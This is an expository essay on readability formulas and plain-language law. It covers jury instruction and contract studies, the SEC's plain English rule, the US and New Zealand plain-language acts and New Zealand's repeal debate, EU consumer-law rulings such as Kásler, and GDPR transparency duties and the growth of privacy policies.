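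Anderson and Davison describe studies in which schoolchildren understood cause and effect better when the text included a conjunction like "because," even though the conjunction made the sentences longer. In one study of fifth and eighth graders, the conjunction helped both good and poor readers. In another study, researchers revised two stories for third graders by replacing unclear pronouns, explaining unfamiliar ideas and making the connections between events explicit. Both skilled and less skilled readers remembered more of the central events from the revised stories. But those versions scored one grade harder on a readability formula, so a publisher with a maximum grade level might have had to reject them.

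### Rewritten jury instructions

Adults also understand legal language better after a careful rewrite, but its readability score may not change. In *Making Legal Language Understandable* (1979), Robert and Veda Charrow studied the instructions that judges read to juries. They first asked 35 people called for jury service in Maryland to explain 14 standard instructions in their own words, according to *Jury Instructions* (Steele and Thornburg, 1988). The Charrows linked the mistakes to particular constructions, including passives, multiple negatives, misplaced phrases and nouns made from verbs. They removed these and tested the new instructions on 48 other jurors. Comprehension improved by 35 percent overall, and by 93 percent for the instruction on agency, the law on when one person is responsible for what another does.

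Bruce and colleagues report that the readability scores of the revised instructions had little to do with how well jurors understood them. Anderson and Davison quote a pair of sentences that shows how this can happen. The original calls it "an essential factor in contributory negligence" that the negligence "contribute as a proximate cause of the injury." The revision says that a negligent plaintiff "actually helped cause his own injury, through his own negligence." Each full sentence has 17 words and 32 syllables, so both have a reading ease of 30.3. The scores don't reflect that the revision names a person and tells the jury what he did.

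Anderson and Davison also say that the Charrows tested a second set of revisions that only shortened words and sentences, and that these did not improve recall. That would be the ideal comparison, but Steele and Thornburg's more detailed account of the study doesn't mention it.

Steele and Thornburg, two law professors, tested whether lawyers could rewrite jury instructions clearly without training in linguistics. Sixty people who had been called for jury service in Dallas each heard five instructions, some in the standard wording and some rewritten, and explained them in their own words. The professors scored the answers against a list of legally important points. Jurors got 12.9 percent of these right with the standard wording and 24.6 percent with the new wording, so they still failed to explain most of the law. The scores were low partly because jurors heard each instruction only once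 and knew nothing about a case it might apply to.

Rewriting a text a second time can improve comprehension further. Steele and Thornburg describe another team's experiment on instructions for an attempted murder case. Paid volunteers answered 51 percent of questions correctly with the standard version, 66 percent with the first rewrite and 80 percent with the second.

All these rewrites changed vocabulary, grammar and often organization together, so the experiments don't show how much each change contributed. They do refute the common excuse that the law is too complicated for better wording to help. California adopted plain-English civil jury instructions in 2003. One of them, which *Tackling Legalese* (2014) quotes, reads: "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember."

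### Contracts and nested clauses

In *Comprehension of Legal Contracts by Non-Experts*, Masson and Waldron (1994) had people without legal training read original and redrafted contracts, paraphrase them and answer questions. Simpler words and sentence structure improved comprehension, but defining or simplifying the legal terms produced no measurable improvement. The second result is a problem for the state laws that exclude every defined word from their readability scores. Comprehension of the redrafted contracts was still fairly low. Masson and Waldron thought this was probably because legal concepts are complex and contradict what people already believe about the law.

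The apparent conflict with the Navy results reflects different starting texts, since legal contracts contain constructions that rarely appear in a reading test. In *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) analyzed about 10 million words of English to compare contracts with nine other genres. Contracts had unusually high rates of rare words, passives, odd capitalization and center-embedded clauses (clauses placed in the middle of another clause). In two experiments with 184 people, readers remembered and understood less of passages with these features. Center-embedding harmed recall more than the other features.

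A nested clause is difficult because the reader has to remember the start of the outer clause until it resumes. Consider this sentence:

"The insurer, if the owner, within thirty days of the loss, sends a claim, will pay for the damage."

The same 19 words are much easier in another order:

"The insurer will pay for the damage if the owner sends a claim within thirty days of the loss."

Both versions score 76.2 because Flesch's formula doesn't measure word order. The same 19 words in alphabetical order would also score 76.2. In practice, untangling nested clauses often produces shorter sentences too, so a rewrite meant to make the text clearer tends to improve the score. But a writer who wants only a better score can leave the nesting alone and shorten the text around it.

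Lawyers don't seem to need contracts written in legalese. In *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), Martínez and colleagues found that lawyers, like non-lawyers, remembered and understood less of a contract in legal style than of a simpler one with the same content. The lawyers judged the simpler contracts equally enforceable, better overall, and more likely to be signed by a client.

*Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) examined why lawyers might keep writing convoluted contracts if they prefer plain ones. Participants were asked to write laws and other texts. They wrote in a more convoluted way when the text was an official law than when it was an unofficial text about equally complex matters. Editing an existing document did not make their writing more convoluted than starting from nothing, which is evidence against the explanation that lawyers write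 this way because they copy old documents and keep adding to them. People seem to think a law should sound a certain way, with nested clauses.

### Five redrafted laws

A different way to test a formula is to see whether it notices the work of good drafters. Wolfgang Alschner, a law professor in Ottawa, and his research team collected five laws that plain-language drafters had rewritten with the aim of keeping the content the same. Only the New Zealand and Minneapolis rewrites became law. The grade level improved in all five:

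| Law | Words per sentence | Syllables per 100 words | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis City Charter | 55 → 19 | 161 → 176 | 24.9 → 12.6 |
| New Zealand contract and commercial law bill | 67 → 43 | 157 → 158 | 29.2 → 19.8 |
| South African equality act, section 12 | 73 → 13 | 211 → 188 | 37.8 → 11.7 |
| Australian takeovers code | 112 → 52 | 162 → 161 | 47.3 → 23.5 |
| British timeshare act | 50 → 30 | 163 → 165 | 23.3 → 15.7 |

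The team published two papers on these laws and drew nearly opposite conclusions. Alschner (2021), in *Validating Readability and Complexity Metrics*, writes that the result validates the Flesch-Kincaid grade level as a proxy for readability. Alschner, D'Alimonte and colleagues (2020), in *Plain Language Assessment of Statutes*, call the grade level a "poor proxy" for how well drafters follow plain-language guidelines and instead count features such as passives and legal jargon.

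The figures give some support to both. The formula does detect an improvement, but in three of the five laws it comes entirely from shorter sentences, because the words became slightly longer on average. In the Minneapolis charter, longer words alone would have raised the grade level by about 1.8, while shorter sentences lowered it by about 14. The charter also shrank from 65,554 words to 12,865, partly because the city moved some sections into separate ordinances, so its content changed as well as its wording.

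All five rewrites were written by people trying to write clearly, so the test can't show whether the formula would also give a better score to a rewrite designed to improve the score without making the law clearer. The cancelled insurance policy suggests that it would. The team also didn't ask anyone to read the laws, so the results compare the formula only with expert drafters' practice and don't measure how much the public understood.

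All the rewritten laws, including the short section from South Africa, would fail the eleventh-grade limit that Texas sets for car contracts. Statutes differ from car contracts, but if experts who set out to write plainly can't meet the limit, a drafter who must meet it will be tempted to cut content or chop up sentences.

### Tests from 2025

Newer studies use better measurements, and the formulas still perform poorly. *Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease* (2025) uses eye tracking, which records how long a reader's eyes rest on each word and how often they go back. The data came from 360 adults reading *Guardian* news articles in their original and simplified forms. Comparing two versions of the same paragraph keeps the subject constant, so a formula can't score well just because articles about physics are harder than articles about football. Traditional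 formulas predicted reading ease poorly, as did newer machine-learning systems and large language models. Basic properties of words, such as how common or predictable they are, were often better predictors.

Eye tracking measures effort, not understanding. A customer might read the split version of the cancellation letter faster than the original and never notice that a reason is missing.

*Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (2025) compares formula scores with people's judgments of simplified texts, many of them simplified by software. The scores generally did not correlate well with the judgments. Such judgments are weaker evidence than a comprehension test, because people can rate a text as simple even if they misunderstood it.

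### The case for using formulas anyway

People who defend the formulas know most of these objections. Klare, for example, warned writers not to aim at the score. He advised them to look for a good short word, not just a short one, and to use the formula afterwards as a check. DuBay (2004), in *The Principles of Readability*, calls words and sentences "the first causes of reading difficulty," which makes improving them the natural place to start.

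The Navy experiments weaken both positions. Duffy and U'Ren followed Klare's advice on readable writing, chose readers and conditions that Klare expected to favor it, and mostly found no useful effect. DuBay's claim is more plausible for words than for sentences, since simpler vocabulary produced the only notable gain. The work on contracts suggests that the claim may also hold for the most convoluted legal prose.

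Formulas are easier to defend as a way to find bad texts. Scoring a thousand pages takes almost no effort, and nobody can test that many on readers every week. Hard texts tend to score badly when the texts differ widely and their writers have no reason to care about the score. A formula would have flagged Citibank's old clause immediately. Formulas are much less reliable for ranking two policies that differ by five points.

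One of Bruce and colleagues' requirements for using a formula is that the text be "honestly written," meaning that nobody wrote it to satisfy the formula. A legal minimum score makes this requirement hard to meet because it gives insurers a reason to edit for the score. An agency could still score documents whose writers gain nothing from the result, such as its own old letters and forms, and then ask a few members of the public to read the ones that score worst.

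## Writing rules and compliance reports, 1978 to 2026

Governments have mostly applied readability scores to documents that businesses write. For their own documents, they have tended to prefer writing advice and duties on officials. In March 1978 President Jimmy Carter signed Executive Order 12044, which required federal agencies to make their regulations "as simple and clear as possible." Before approving a significant regulation, an agency head had to decide that it was in plain English and that the people who had to comply could understand it. The order gave no method for deciding either, and Carter did not intend it to create new grounds for a lawsuit. President Reagan revoked it in February 1981.

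### The SEC's six principles

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, gave writers more specific instructions. It regulates the sale of shares and bonds to the public, and a company that wants to sell them has to publish a prospectus describing its business, its finances and the risks of investing. In January 1998 the SEC adopted a plain English rule for these documents, Rule 421(d), which took effect that October. The rule covers the front and back covers, the summary and the section on risk factors, which are the parts an ordinary investor is most likely to read. Their language must substantially comply with each of six principles:

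- short sentences
- definite, concrete, everyday words
- the active voice
- tables or bullet lists for complex material, whenever possible
- no legal jargon or highly technical business terms
- no multiple negatives

The company also has to organize and design these sections for easy reading.

Rule 421(d) is a features standard, but unlike Connecticut's measurable tests, it sets no numerical limits, so someone has to judge whether a sentence is short. That judgment is still narrower than deciding whether a whole prospectus is "plain."

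A companion provision, Rule 421(b), requires the entire prospectus to be "clear, concise and understandable." Under this rule, companies are not to rely on glossaries and defined terms as the main way of explaining information. Florida's insurance law has nearly the opposite effect, because drafters can improve a policy's readability score by defining its difficult words.

The SEC also published *A Plain English Handbook* (1998), which warns that no readability formula can show whether writers have conveyed the information clearly. It notes that one formula puts Einstein's theory of relativity at a fifth-grade reading level. In the preface, the investor Warren Buffett recommends writing for a particular person. When he writes his company's annual report, he pretends to be talking to his sisters, who are intelligent but not experts in finance.

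### Enforcement through staff comments

A company can't complete a public offering until its registration statement, which contains the prospectus, takes effect. SEC staff may read the draft first and send written comments, which can include objections to particular words or passages. The company then revises the draft or explains why it shouldn't change. Companies usually ask the SEC to make the statement effective on a chosen day, and in 1998 the SEC gave itself the power to refuse such requests if a company had made no genuine effort to write in plain English. A delay can cost a company far more than New York's $50 penalty for an unclear contract.

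This procedure partly solves the problem with vague standards, because staff who have read the passage comment while the drafter can still change it. It also makes simple gaming harder, since a person reading the draft can notice when splitting a sentence has removed a reason.

Checking documents by reading them takes a lot of staff time, and the SEC could do it only because its staff were already reviewing prospectuses for other reasons. Even so, they do not review every filing. The reviewer is usually a lawyer or an accountant, to whom terms like "subordinated debt" may seem ordinary.

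### What changed after 1998

Company filings began to look more like what the SEC had asked for. *Regulation and Financial Disclosure* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) used the SEC's own guidance to build a measure that counts features such as passive verbs, legal jargon and long sentences. Prospectuses improved on this measure after the rule took effect, as did annual reports, which the rule did not then cover. *A Plain English Measure of Financial Reporting Readability* (Bonsall, Leone and colleagues, 2017) used commercial editing software that detects similar faults and also found an improvement in prospectuses.

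These results are good evidence that companies followed the rule, but weaker evidence that investors understood more, because both measures count features that the SEC had told companies to change. A company could have scored better by removing passive verbs even if its account of its debts remained incomprehensible.

In *Processing Fluency and Investors' Reactions to Disclosure Readability* (2012), Kristina Rennekamp gave small investors either a more or a less readable version of a company's press release, based on the SEC's advice. Those who read the clearer version raised their valuation of the company more after good news and lowered it more after bad news. She attributes this to people feeling more able to rely on a text that is easy to read. That feeling helps an investor when the press release is accurate, but it could also make a misleading one more persuasive.

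Annual reports meanwhile became much longer. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, with more repetition and boilerplate. Three topics, including risk factors, accounted for almost all of the growth. Since the end of 2005 the SEC has required a risk factors section in annual reports and has applied Rule 421(d) to it. A company can follow all six of the rule's principles in every sentence and still list so many risks that readers can't tell which ones matter. In 2020 the SEC responded by requiring companies to add a summary of no more than two pages if their risk factors run to more than 15.

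### The Fog index and company filings

In a 2007 speech the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, suggested that readability formulas might soon help judge whether companies were complying with the plain English rules. One of the formulas he named was the Fog index, which researchers were already using on annual reports. Robert Gunning, an American writing consultant, had published it in 1952:

Fog index = 0.4 × (words ÷ sentences + 100 × complex words ÷ words)

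A complex word has three or more syllables, with a few exceptions. The result estimates the years of schooling a reader needs.

In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014), Loughran and McDonald argue that both parts of the equation fail on company filings. The long words that occur most often in annual reports include "company," "financial," "management" and "operations," which no investor finds difficult. Two invented sentences of ten words each show the effect:

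- "The company will tell its employees about the new management." Three of the ten words are complex, so the index is 0.4 × (10 + 30) = 16, the level of a college graduate.
- "The notes rank pari passu with all our bank debt." None of the words is complex, so the index is 0.4 × (10 + 0) = 4, the level of a fourth grader.

Few fourth graders would understand that the second sentence means the noteholders and the banks have equal claims if the company can't pay everyone.

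Sentence length is a more reasonable sign of difficulty, but it is hard to measure in annual reports. They are full of headings, tables, lists and abbreviations, so software often can't reliably detect where a sentence ends. The earlier insurance statutes included definitions meant to settle this question.

Loughran and McDonald compared possible measures of how well annual reports communicate by looking at what happened after companies filed them. They reasoned that a report that communicates well should leave investors less uncertain about what the company is worth. The share price should then fluctuate less in the following weeks, and analysts should disagree less about future earnings. The report's file size predicted these outcomes better than the Fog index did.

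File size has its own problems. Bonsall and colleagues found that much of its variation over time came from formatting code and other content unrelated to the report's text. A large company with a complicated business may also have a long report and an uncertain share price even if the report is well written. Analysts and share prices also mostly reflect how professionals read, but the SEC wrote its rule for ordinary investors. File size would be a bad target for regulation because the easiest way to reduce it is to leave information out.

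### The Plain Writing Act of 2010

Congress took a different approach to the federal government's own writing in the Plain Writing Act, which President Obama signed in October 2010. The act defines plain writing as writing that is "clear, concise, well-organized" and follows other best practices suited to the subject and audience. It covers documents that people need to get a federal benefit or service or to file taxes, and documents that describe benefits or explain how to comply with federal requirements. It excludes regulations, which Carter's order had tried to improve.

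The definition is a descriptive standard, and the act adds a set of administrative duties. Each agency must:

- put one or more senior officials in charge of plain writing
- tell employees about the act and train them
- set up a process for overseeing compliance
- maintain a plain writing section on its website and name people the public can contact
- publish a compliance report every year

The Plain Writing Act of 2010 bars courts from reviewing whether an agency complies with it, and gives no one an enforceable right to a clear document. A taxpayer who can't understand a form can still complain to the agency's contact person. Each agency also writes its own compliance report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, lists a report for each year up to April 2025, following instructions from the White House budget office.

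The Center for Plain Language, a nonprofit, has issued independent report cards since 2012. Its early cards graded agencies on the act's administrative requirements separately from their writing, so an agency could get a high mark for its training and a low one for its web pages. The Center's *2024 Federal Plain Language Report Card* (2024) graded 10 major public services from A to F on whether readers get what they need, and whether they can find, understand and use it. Primary care at the Veterans Health Administration, for instance, got a B-minus.

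Those are the right questions, and the Center comes much closer to answering them than an agency that counts its own training sessions. But its grades come from reviewers who apply criteria to the text. An experienced reviewer can spot a missing deadline or an unexplained acronym, but she is less likely to notice a misunderstanding she doesn't share, such as a veteran taking "primary care" to mean emergency treatment.

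The act is still in force in 2026, and outsiders have begun using AI to check compliance. GovWhitePapers' *Plain Writing 2026* (2026) reports that 31 federal websites audited in April 2026 had an average score of 57.4, and that 45 percent of the agencies failed. The audit found 795 jargon terms and 370 undefined acronyms. Software makes it easy to repeat such an audit every month, but a low jargon count is only a proxy for whether readers understand the page.

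### New Zealand's Plain Language Act

New Zealand passed a similar law in October 2022, and the debate over repealing it has made an unusual amount of evidence public. The *Plain Language Act 2022* defines plain language as language that is "appropriate to the intended audience" and "clear, concise, and well organised." The bill originally referred to a "recognised guideline," a term that the New Zealand Law Society's *Plain Language Bill* (2022) criticized as too broad to be meaningful.

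The act applies to documents in English that tell the general public about government services or requirements that affect them. It exempts an email to one applicant but covers a template for such emails. It applies to older documents only when an agency makes more than minor changes to them.

The Plain Language Act 2022 requires an agency to "take reasonable steps" to ensure that its documents use plain language, but does not require the documents to be plain. Government departments owe this duty only to the Public Service Commissioner, who oversees the public service, and other state bodies called Crown agents owe it only to their minister. No one can enforce the act in court. *Repealing the Plain Language Act 2022* (2024), a Public Service Commission briefing to the responsible minister, explains that lawmakers avoided a direct duty to use plain language after receiving advice that agencies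 might face legal challenges.

Each agency must appoint at least one plain language officer, who teaches employees about the act, handles feedback from the public and ensures compliance. The agency reports to the commissioner every year, the commissioner reports to the minister, and the minister presents the report to Parliament. The commission's guidance set out five steps for complying: appoint an officer, provide training and resources, set up a feedback process, consider plain language in internal procedures, and report. It did not explain in detail how to write plainly, since other guides already did.

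### What the compliance forms asked

For its first report, *Annual Report 2023* (2023), the Public Service Commission asked agencies whether they had an officer, what kind of role it was, how they had told staff about the act, and what they had done about training, resources and public feedback. The commission reported that all of them had appointed an officer, each an existing employee with added responsibilities. Many had written style guides or checklists, but some needed to get better at identifying complaints about unclear language. The commission's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) describes intranet notices, networks of "plain language champions" and training workshops. Neither report includes measurements of documents or readers.

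The Ministry of Social Development's answers show how little the forms could reveal. Its *Official Information Act request* (2025) reproduces its returns for the first two years. The ministry runs the welfare system, so many people badly need to understand its letters. In the first year it reported that it had an officer and had emailed its staff, but had no new training and no arrangements for feedback about plain language. It complained that some questions were hard to answer yes or no and took no account of existing expertise or of variation across the ministry. In the second year it reported that plain language was part of its sign-off process for public documents, and that it had received no feedback from the public.

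That last answer could mean that everyone understood the ministry's letters. It could equally mean that confused people didn't know whom to tell, or phoned about their benefit without mentioning plain language. The ministry could have learned more by counting how many applications came back incomplete or how many callers asked what a letter meant, but the form had no question about either.

The US act has the same weakness, as this comparison with the SEC rule shows:

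| Scheme | Duty | Who checks | What the checks cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 421(d) | Follow six writing principles | SEC staff, before the sale | The words of the prospectus |
| US Plain Writing Act | Use plain writing in covered documents | The agency itself | Officials, training, web pages, processes |
| New Zealand's act | Take reasonable steps toward plain language | The commissioner or a minister | Officers, training, resources, feedback |

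None of the three requires testing documents with readers. SEC staff at least read the text, whereas a New Zealand agency could answer every question on the form correctly without anyone reading any of its documents.

Officials understandably asked about activity, because an agency knows whether it has appointed an officer, every agency can answer the same question, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste in prose. The reports rest on the assumption that training improves writing. That may be true, but they contain no data that could show otherwise.

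This also leaves the act's definition without any practical content. The act excludes the courts, which might have worked out the definition's meaning case by case, and the commissioner's forms had no question about whether a leaflet was clear. After two years of reports, no agency had learned from them what "clear, concise, and well organised" required.

### The case for repeal

A center-right coalition took office in late 2023. In February 2024, ten months after the act came into force, the responsible minister asked to add its repeal to the government's legislative program. At the end of 2024, the Cabinet agreed to the repeal.

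The Cabinet paper in the Public Service Commission's *Repealing the Plain Language Act 2022* (2025) calls the act's aim worthy but gives two main reasons for ending it. One is the cost of compliance, especially the annual reports. The other comes from the Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, which had recommended against the original bill, partly because plain language is too subjective and dependent on context for legislation to be flexible enough. The committee also warned that requiring one approach from every agency could waste money and create legal risk.

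The government's own evidence weakens the argument about cost. The same Cabinet paper says the act was implemented with "minimal resource demand on agencies," and that removing the officers would not affect staff numbers. One anonymous response to the 2024 survey, in the Public Service Commission's *Information request regarding the Plain Language Act 2022* (2025), was recorded as taking 06:04 to complete, apparently just over six minutes. Gathering the answers may have taken longer, but nobody worked out the total. The official disclosure statement for the repeal, the Public Service Commission's *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill* (2025), records "no" for whether there was any published evaluation behind the policy, any analysis of the size of its costs and benefits, or any outside consultation.

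The argument about context is stronger. A leaflet for beekeepers and a letter about a disability benefit need different vocabulary, and a single score or checklist would suit one of them badly. But New Zealand's act had neither a score nor a checklist. Its definition explicitly depended on the intended audience, which gave agencies all the flexibility they needed, but no one was responsible for deciding whether they used it well.

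The government itself came close to making this criticism. The explanatory note to the New Zealand Parliament's *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill* (2025) argues that the activities the act requires "do not directly contribute to the better use of plain language." Judith Collins, the minister who introduced the repeal, said agencies "had to report to someone on something no one was quite clear on," according to Inside Government's *Plain Language Act to be silenced*.

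That is a fair description of the forms, but lawmakers had weakened the duty in 2022 because of worries about lawsuits, leaving mostly paperwork. Officials had also told the minister about alternatives that might do more, such as auditing, mandatory training, formal expectations for chief executives and questions from parliamentary committees. They warned that these, particularly the first two, would probably cost more. The Cabinet paper instead proposed telling agencies that the government still supported plain language and expected them to continue using it.

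### The case for keeping the act

Opponents of repeal mainly cited the needs of people who struggle with official language. The Disabled Persons Assembly (DPA) pointed out that plain documents are easier to translate into sign language and into Easy Read, a simplified format for people with learning disabilities. DPA's *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill* (2025) also argues that repeal would breach the United Nations convention on disability rights, which covers access to information. The Public Service Commission rejected this argument in its *Response to complaint about Plain Language Act Repeal Bill*, on the ground that agencies can still write plainly without a law.

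In *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill*, Sudden and Campbell (2025) wrote on behalf of a council of Christian social services. The council's member organizations had met young people who became homeless because they could not navigate the requirements of Work and Income, the welfare service run by the Ministry of Social Development. The ministry's compliance form has no place to record such cases. Sudden and Campbell still thought the reporting duty was worth keeping because it makes agencies take responsibility for the problem. Without it, they expected plain language to become a "nice to have".

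Some evidence supports their view. Creative New Zealand, the national arts council, wrote in *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill* (2025) that the act had prompted it to ensure access for all the communities it serves. An organization may respond to a law that hardly anyone enforces, as New York businesses did when they rewrote their contracts in 1978. But this is one agency's description of itself, and it includes no results from readers.

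The claim that the act makes government accountable is harder to support. In its 2024 survey, the commission told agencies that its report to Parliament would not identify their individual answers. A member of Parliament could learn that "most agencies" had put information on an intranet, but not which ones had done nothing. Finding out about the Ministry of Social Development took a separate request under the freedom of information law.

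PRINZ's *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill Submission*, from New Zealand's public relations institute, opposes repeal. It cites research by the plain-language consultancy Write, which found that only 23 percent of agencies showed a strong commitment to plain language. PRINZ concluded that agencies needed more pressure, but a supporter of repeal could use the same figure to argue that the act had failed. Without a comparable figure from before 2023, it is impossible to tell whether the act raised the share.

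Almost all public submissions opposed repeal. A campaigner who used AI to sort them reported in OpenAccess' *98 per cent oppose plain language act repeal* that only 9 of 1,657 supported repeal. The campaigner later revised the share opposed from 98 to 96 percent as Parliament published more submissions. People who write to a committee are not a random sample, and a popular law can still be ineffective.

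### The repeal bill after the 2026 election

The repeal bill passed its first reading in 2025 but was still awaiting its second on April 16, 2026, according to New Zealand Parliament's progress page, *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill* (2026). Parliament dissolved before the general election of November 7. Unfinished bills lapse when Parliament dissolves for an election, although the next Parliament can vote to reinstate them.

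The coalition may no longer have the votes to do that alone. Its three parties won 65 of the 130 seats, according to News Wire's *Final New Zealand election count leaves the coalition one seat short* (2026), and the centrist Opportunity Party won seven. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon would need Opportunity's support to stay in power. If the other opposition parties opposed reviving an unfinished repeal bill, the coalition would need Opportunity to vote for it or abstain.

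## Plain language as a legal duty in Europe, 1993 to 2026

Courts do not rule on the definition of plain language in New Zealand's act, but European judges have had to decide what the shorter phrase "plain, intelligible language" means in consumer law.

The phrase "plain, intelligible language" comes from the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993) on unfair terms in consumer contracts. A directive tells member states what their national laws must achieve. Article 5 requires written terms to be in plain, intelligible language, and if a term's meaning is doubtful, the interpretation most favorable to the consumer prevails.

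Article 4(2) gives businesses a stronger reason to write clearly. Courts can strike out unfair terms, but they can't review the fairness of the main bargain or the price "in so far as these terms are in plain intelligible language." A lender that puts the cost of a loan in an obscure clause loses this protection. If a court then finds the clause unfair, the borrower no longer has to honor it, which is a serious risk for a bank with thousands of similar loans.

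### A loan in Swiss francs

The directive contains no readability score or checklist, so its meaning depended on disputes such as one over a mortgage from a Hungarian bank. Árpád Kásler and Hajnalka Káslerné Rábai received and repaid forints, but the bank recorded their debt in Swiss francs. It calculated the debt at the rate at which it bought francs, and the repayments at the higher rate at which it sold them.

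Suppose the bank buys francs at 150 forints and sells them at 153. A loan of 15 million forints then becomes a debt of 100,000 francs. Repaying it costs 15.3 million forints, so the borrower owes an extra 300,000 forints before interest, even if the exchange rate never moves.

A contract could describe this in very simple words: "You repay the loan in forints at the bank's selling rate for francs." That sentence has 13 words and 16 syllables, so its Flesch reading ease is 89.5. But someone who understood every word could still miss the extra cost, because it depends on a different rate in another part of the contract.

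In *Árpád Kásler and Hajnalka Káslerné Rábai v OTP Jelzálogbank Zrt* (2014), the EU Court of Justice held that a term must be more than "grammatically intelligible." The contract must also explain how the currency conversion works and how it relates to the terms on paying out the loan, so that the consumer can work out what the loan will cost her.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves national courts to apply it. It told Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, to consider an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. The Kúria also had to take into account the lender's advertising and what the lender told the borrowers during negotiations, so an official with only the contract couldn't carry out this test.

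### How the cases add up

A year before *Kásler*, the Court ruled in *RWE Vertrieb*, a case about gas contracts, that a supplier that reserves the right to change its prices has to explain the reason and the method clearly enough for customers to foresee the changes. Merely referring to a provision of national law is not enough. *Kásler* applied similar reasoning to loans. In mid-June 2014, the Kúria issued a general ruling on foreign-currency loans in Hungary.

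The phrase "plain, intelligible language" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, but later drafters can learn from each ruling some of what it requires before they write. By 2015 a bank's lawyer knew that she had to explain the gap between two exchange rates, which she could not have worked out from the phrase alone in 1993.

In 2015 the Court extended the test to insurance. Jean-Claude Van Hove had a policy meant to cover his loan payments if he became unable to work. After an accident he could not return to his old job, but the insurer stopped paying because its doctor thought he could do suitable part-time work. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Court told the French judges to decide first whether the term belonged to the main subject of the contract. If it did, they had to ask whether it was precise and plain enough for Van Hove to evaluate its economic consequences. "Total incapacity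 for work" consists of fairly ordinary words, but a borrower could easily think it covers someone who can no longer do his job.

The test is whether an average consumer could have understood these consequences, so a summary on LexBlog goes too far when it concludes that insurers must "make sure" their customers understand them. A judge can apply this test without asking any consumers, whereas EU law on medicine leaflets involves readers.

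Asking about consequences is still a much better test than counting syllables, because it can detect a cost hidden in a simple sentence. But it is slow. More than twenty years passed between the directive and *Kásler*, and courts can only clarify the terms that somebody brings to them. Satisfying the test also usually takes more words, since the bank has to explain its two exchange rates and perhaps give an example.

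### Article 12 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) added a legal duty to be concise. It has applied directly in every member state since May 25, 2018. Article 12 requires organizations to tell people how they use personal data "in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language." Articles 13 and 14 list what organizations must disclose, including why they use the data, their legal basis for doing so, who receives the data, how long they keep it, and people's rights to correct or delete it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

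The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection regulators, explained the wording of Article 12 in detail in its *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), so companies could learn what regulators expected without waiting for court cases. Under the guidelines, a text is "intelligible" if an average member of the intended audience should understand it. An organization that is unsure can test its notice on a panel of users. The guidelines also recommend the active voice and warn against words like "may," "might," "some," "often" and "possible." A company that uses them should be able to show why it couldn't avoid them.

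The guidance thus added a checklist to a descriptive standard. It also advises companies that use data in complex or unexpected ways to separately explain the most important consequences for the person concerned. This advice is close to the test in *Kásler*.

The guidelines give "We may use your personal data to offer personalised services" as one example of poor practice, because it is unclear what the personalization involves. A better example says that the company will record which articles a visitor clicks on and use the record to choose advertisements that match her interests. This is much more informative, but it is a single sentence of 44 words.

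| Example | Words | Syllables | Reading ease | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 10 | 19 | 35.9 | 10.7 |
| Specific | 44 | 65 | 37.2 | 19.0 |

The specific sentence scores as slightly easier than the vague one on the Flesch reading ease formula, but as more than eight years harder on the Flesch grade level formula. Neither formula measures whether a sentence tells the visitor what will happen to her data, which only the specific one does. A good editor could split the specific sentence into three without losing anything, but it would still be about four times as long as the vague version.

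### Three fines

In January 2019 the French regulator fined Google €50 million. It found that Google had scattered essential information across several documents, so that users sometimes needed five or six steps to reach it. It also found that Google had described its purposes too vaguely for users to understand how much it did with their data. The fine also covered a lack of valid consent to personalized advertising, so the full amount can't be attributed to the unclear notices alone.

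In 2021 the Dutch regulator fined TikTok €750,000 for giving Dutch users, many of them young children, a privacy statement in English. The decision concerned only the clarity of the information, but it was an easy case because the regulator could tell that the statement was in the wrong language without judging the quality of its prose.

AI developers have the same duties. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan et al., 2025) describes a €15 million fine that the Italian regulator imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT. The regulator found that OpenAI lacked an adequate legal basis for processing users' data and had not told them enough about it, in breach of Articles 12 and 13 among others. OpenAI said it would appeal. A general finding about transparency can cover two separate faults, missing information and unclear information.

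### What happened to privacy policies

Companies responded to the GDPR mainly by adding text. In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018) tracked the privacy policies of the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, a total of 6,759 sites with policies in 24 languages. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018 and 3,603 in late May, just after the law took effect. The early averages come from an internet archive that didn't have every policy, so some of the growth may reflect which sites it had saved.

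*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) avoided that problem by comparing two versions of each of 6,278 English-language policies, one from before May 2018 and one from after. On average, policies on sites popular in the EU became 35 percent longer, and those in a worldwide sample became 25 percent longer.

Two studies covered longer periods. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020) collected more than a million policies from over 130,000 websites. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) analyzed 56,416 different policy texts dating from 1996 to 2021, mostly from popular sites.

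| Study | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degeling and colleagues | Mean words, popular sites in the EU | 2,145 (March 2016) | 3,603 (late May 2018) |
| Linden and colleagues | Mean words, EU sample | 1,936 (before the GDPR) | 2,621 (after) |
| Linden and colleagues | Mean words, worldwide sample | 1,709 (before the GDPR) | 2,140 (after) |
| Amos and colleagues | Median words | 876 (early 2009) | 1,522 (late 2019) |
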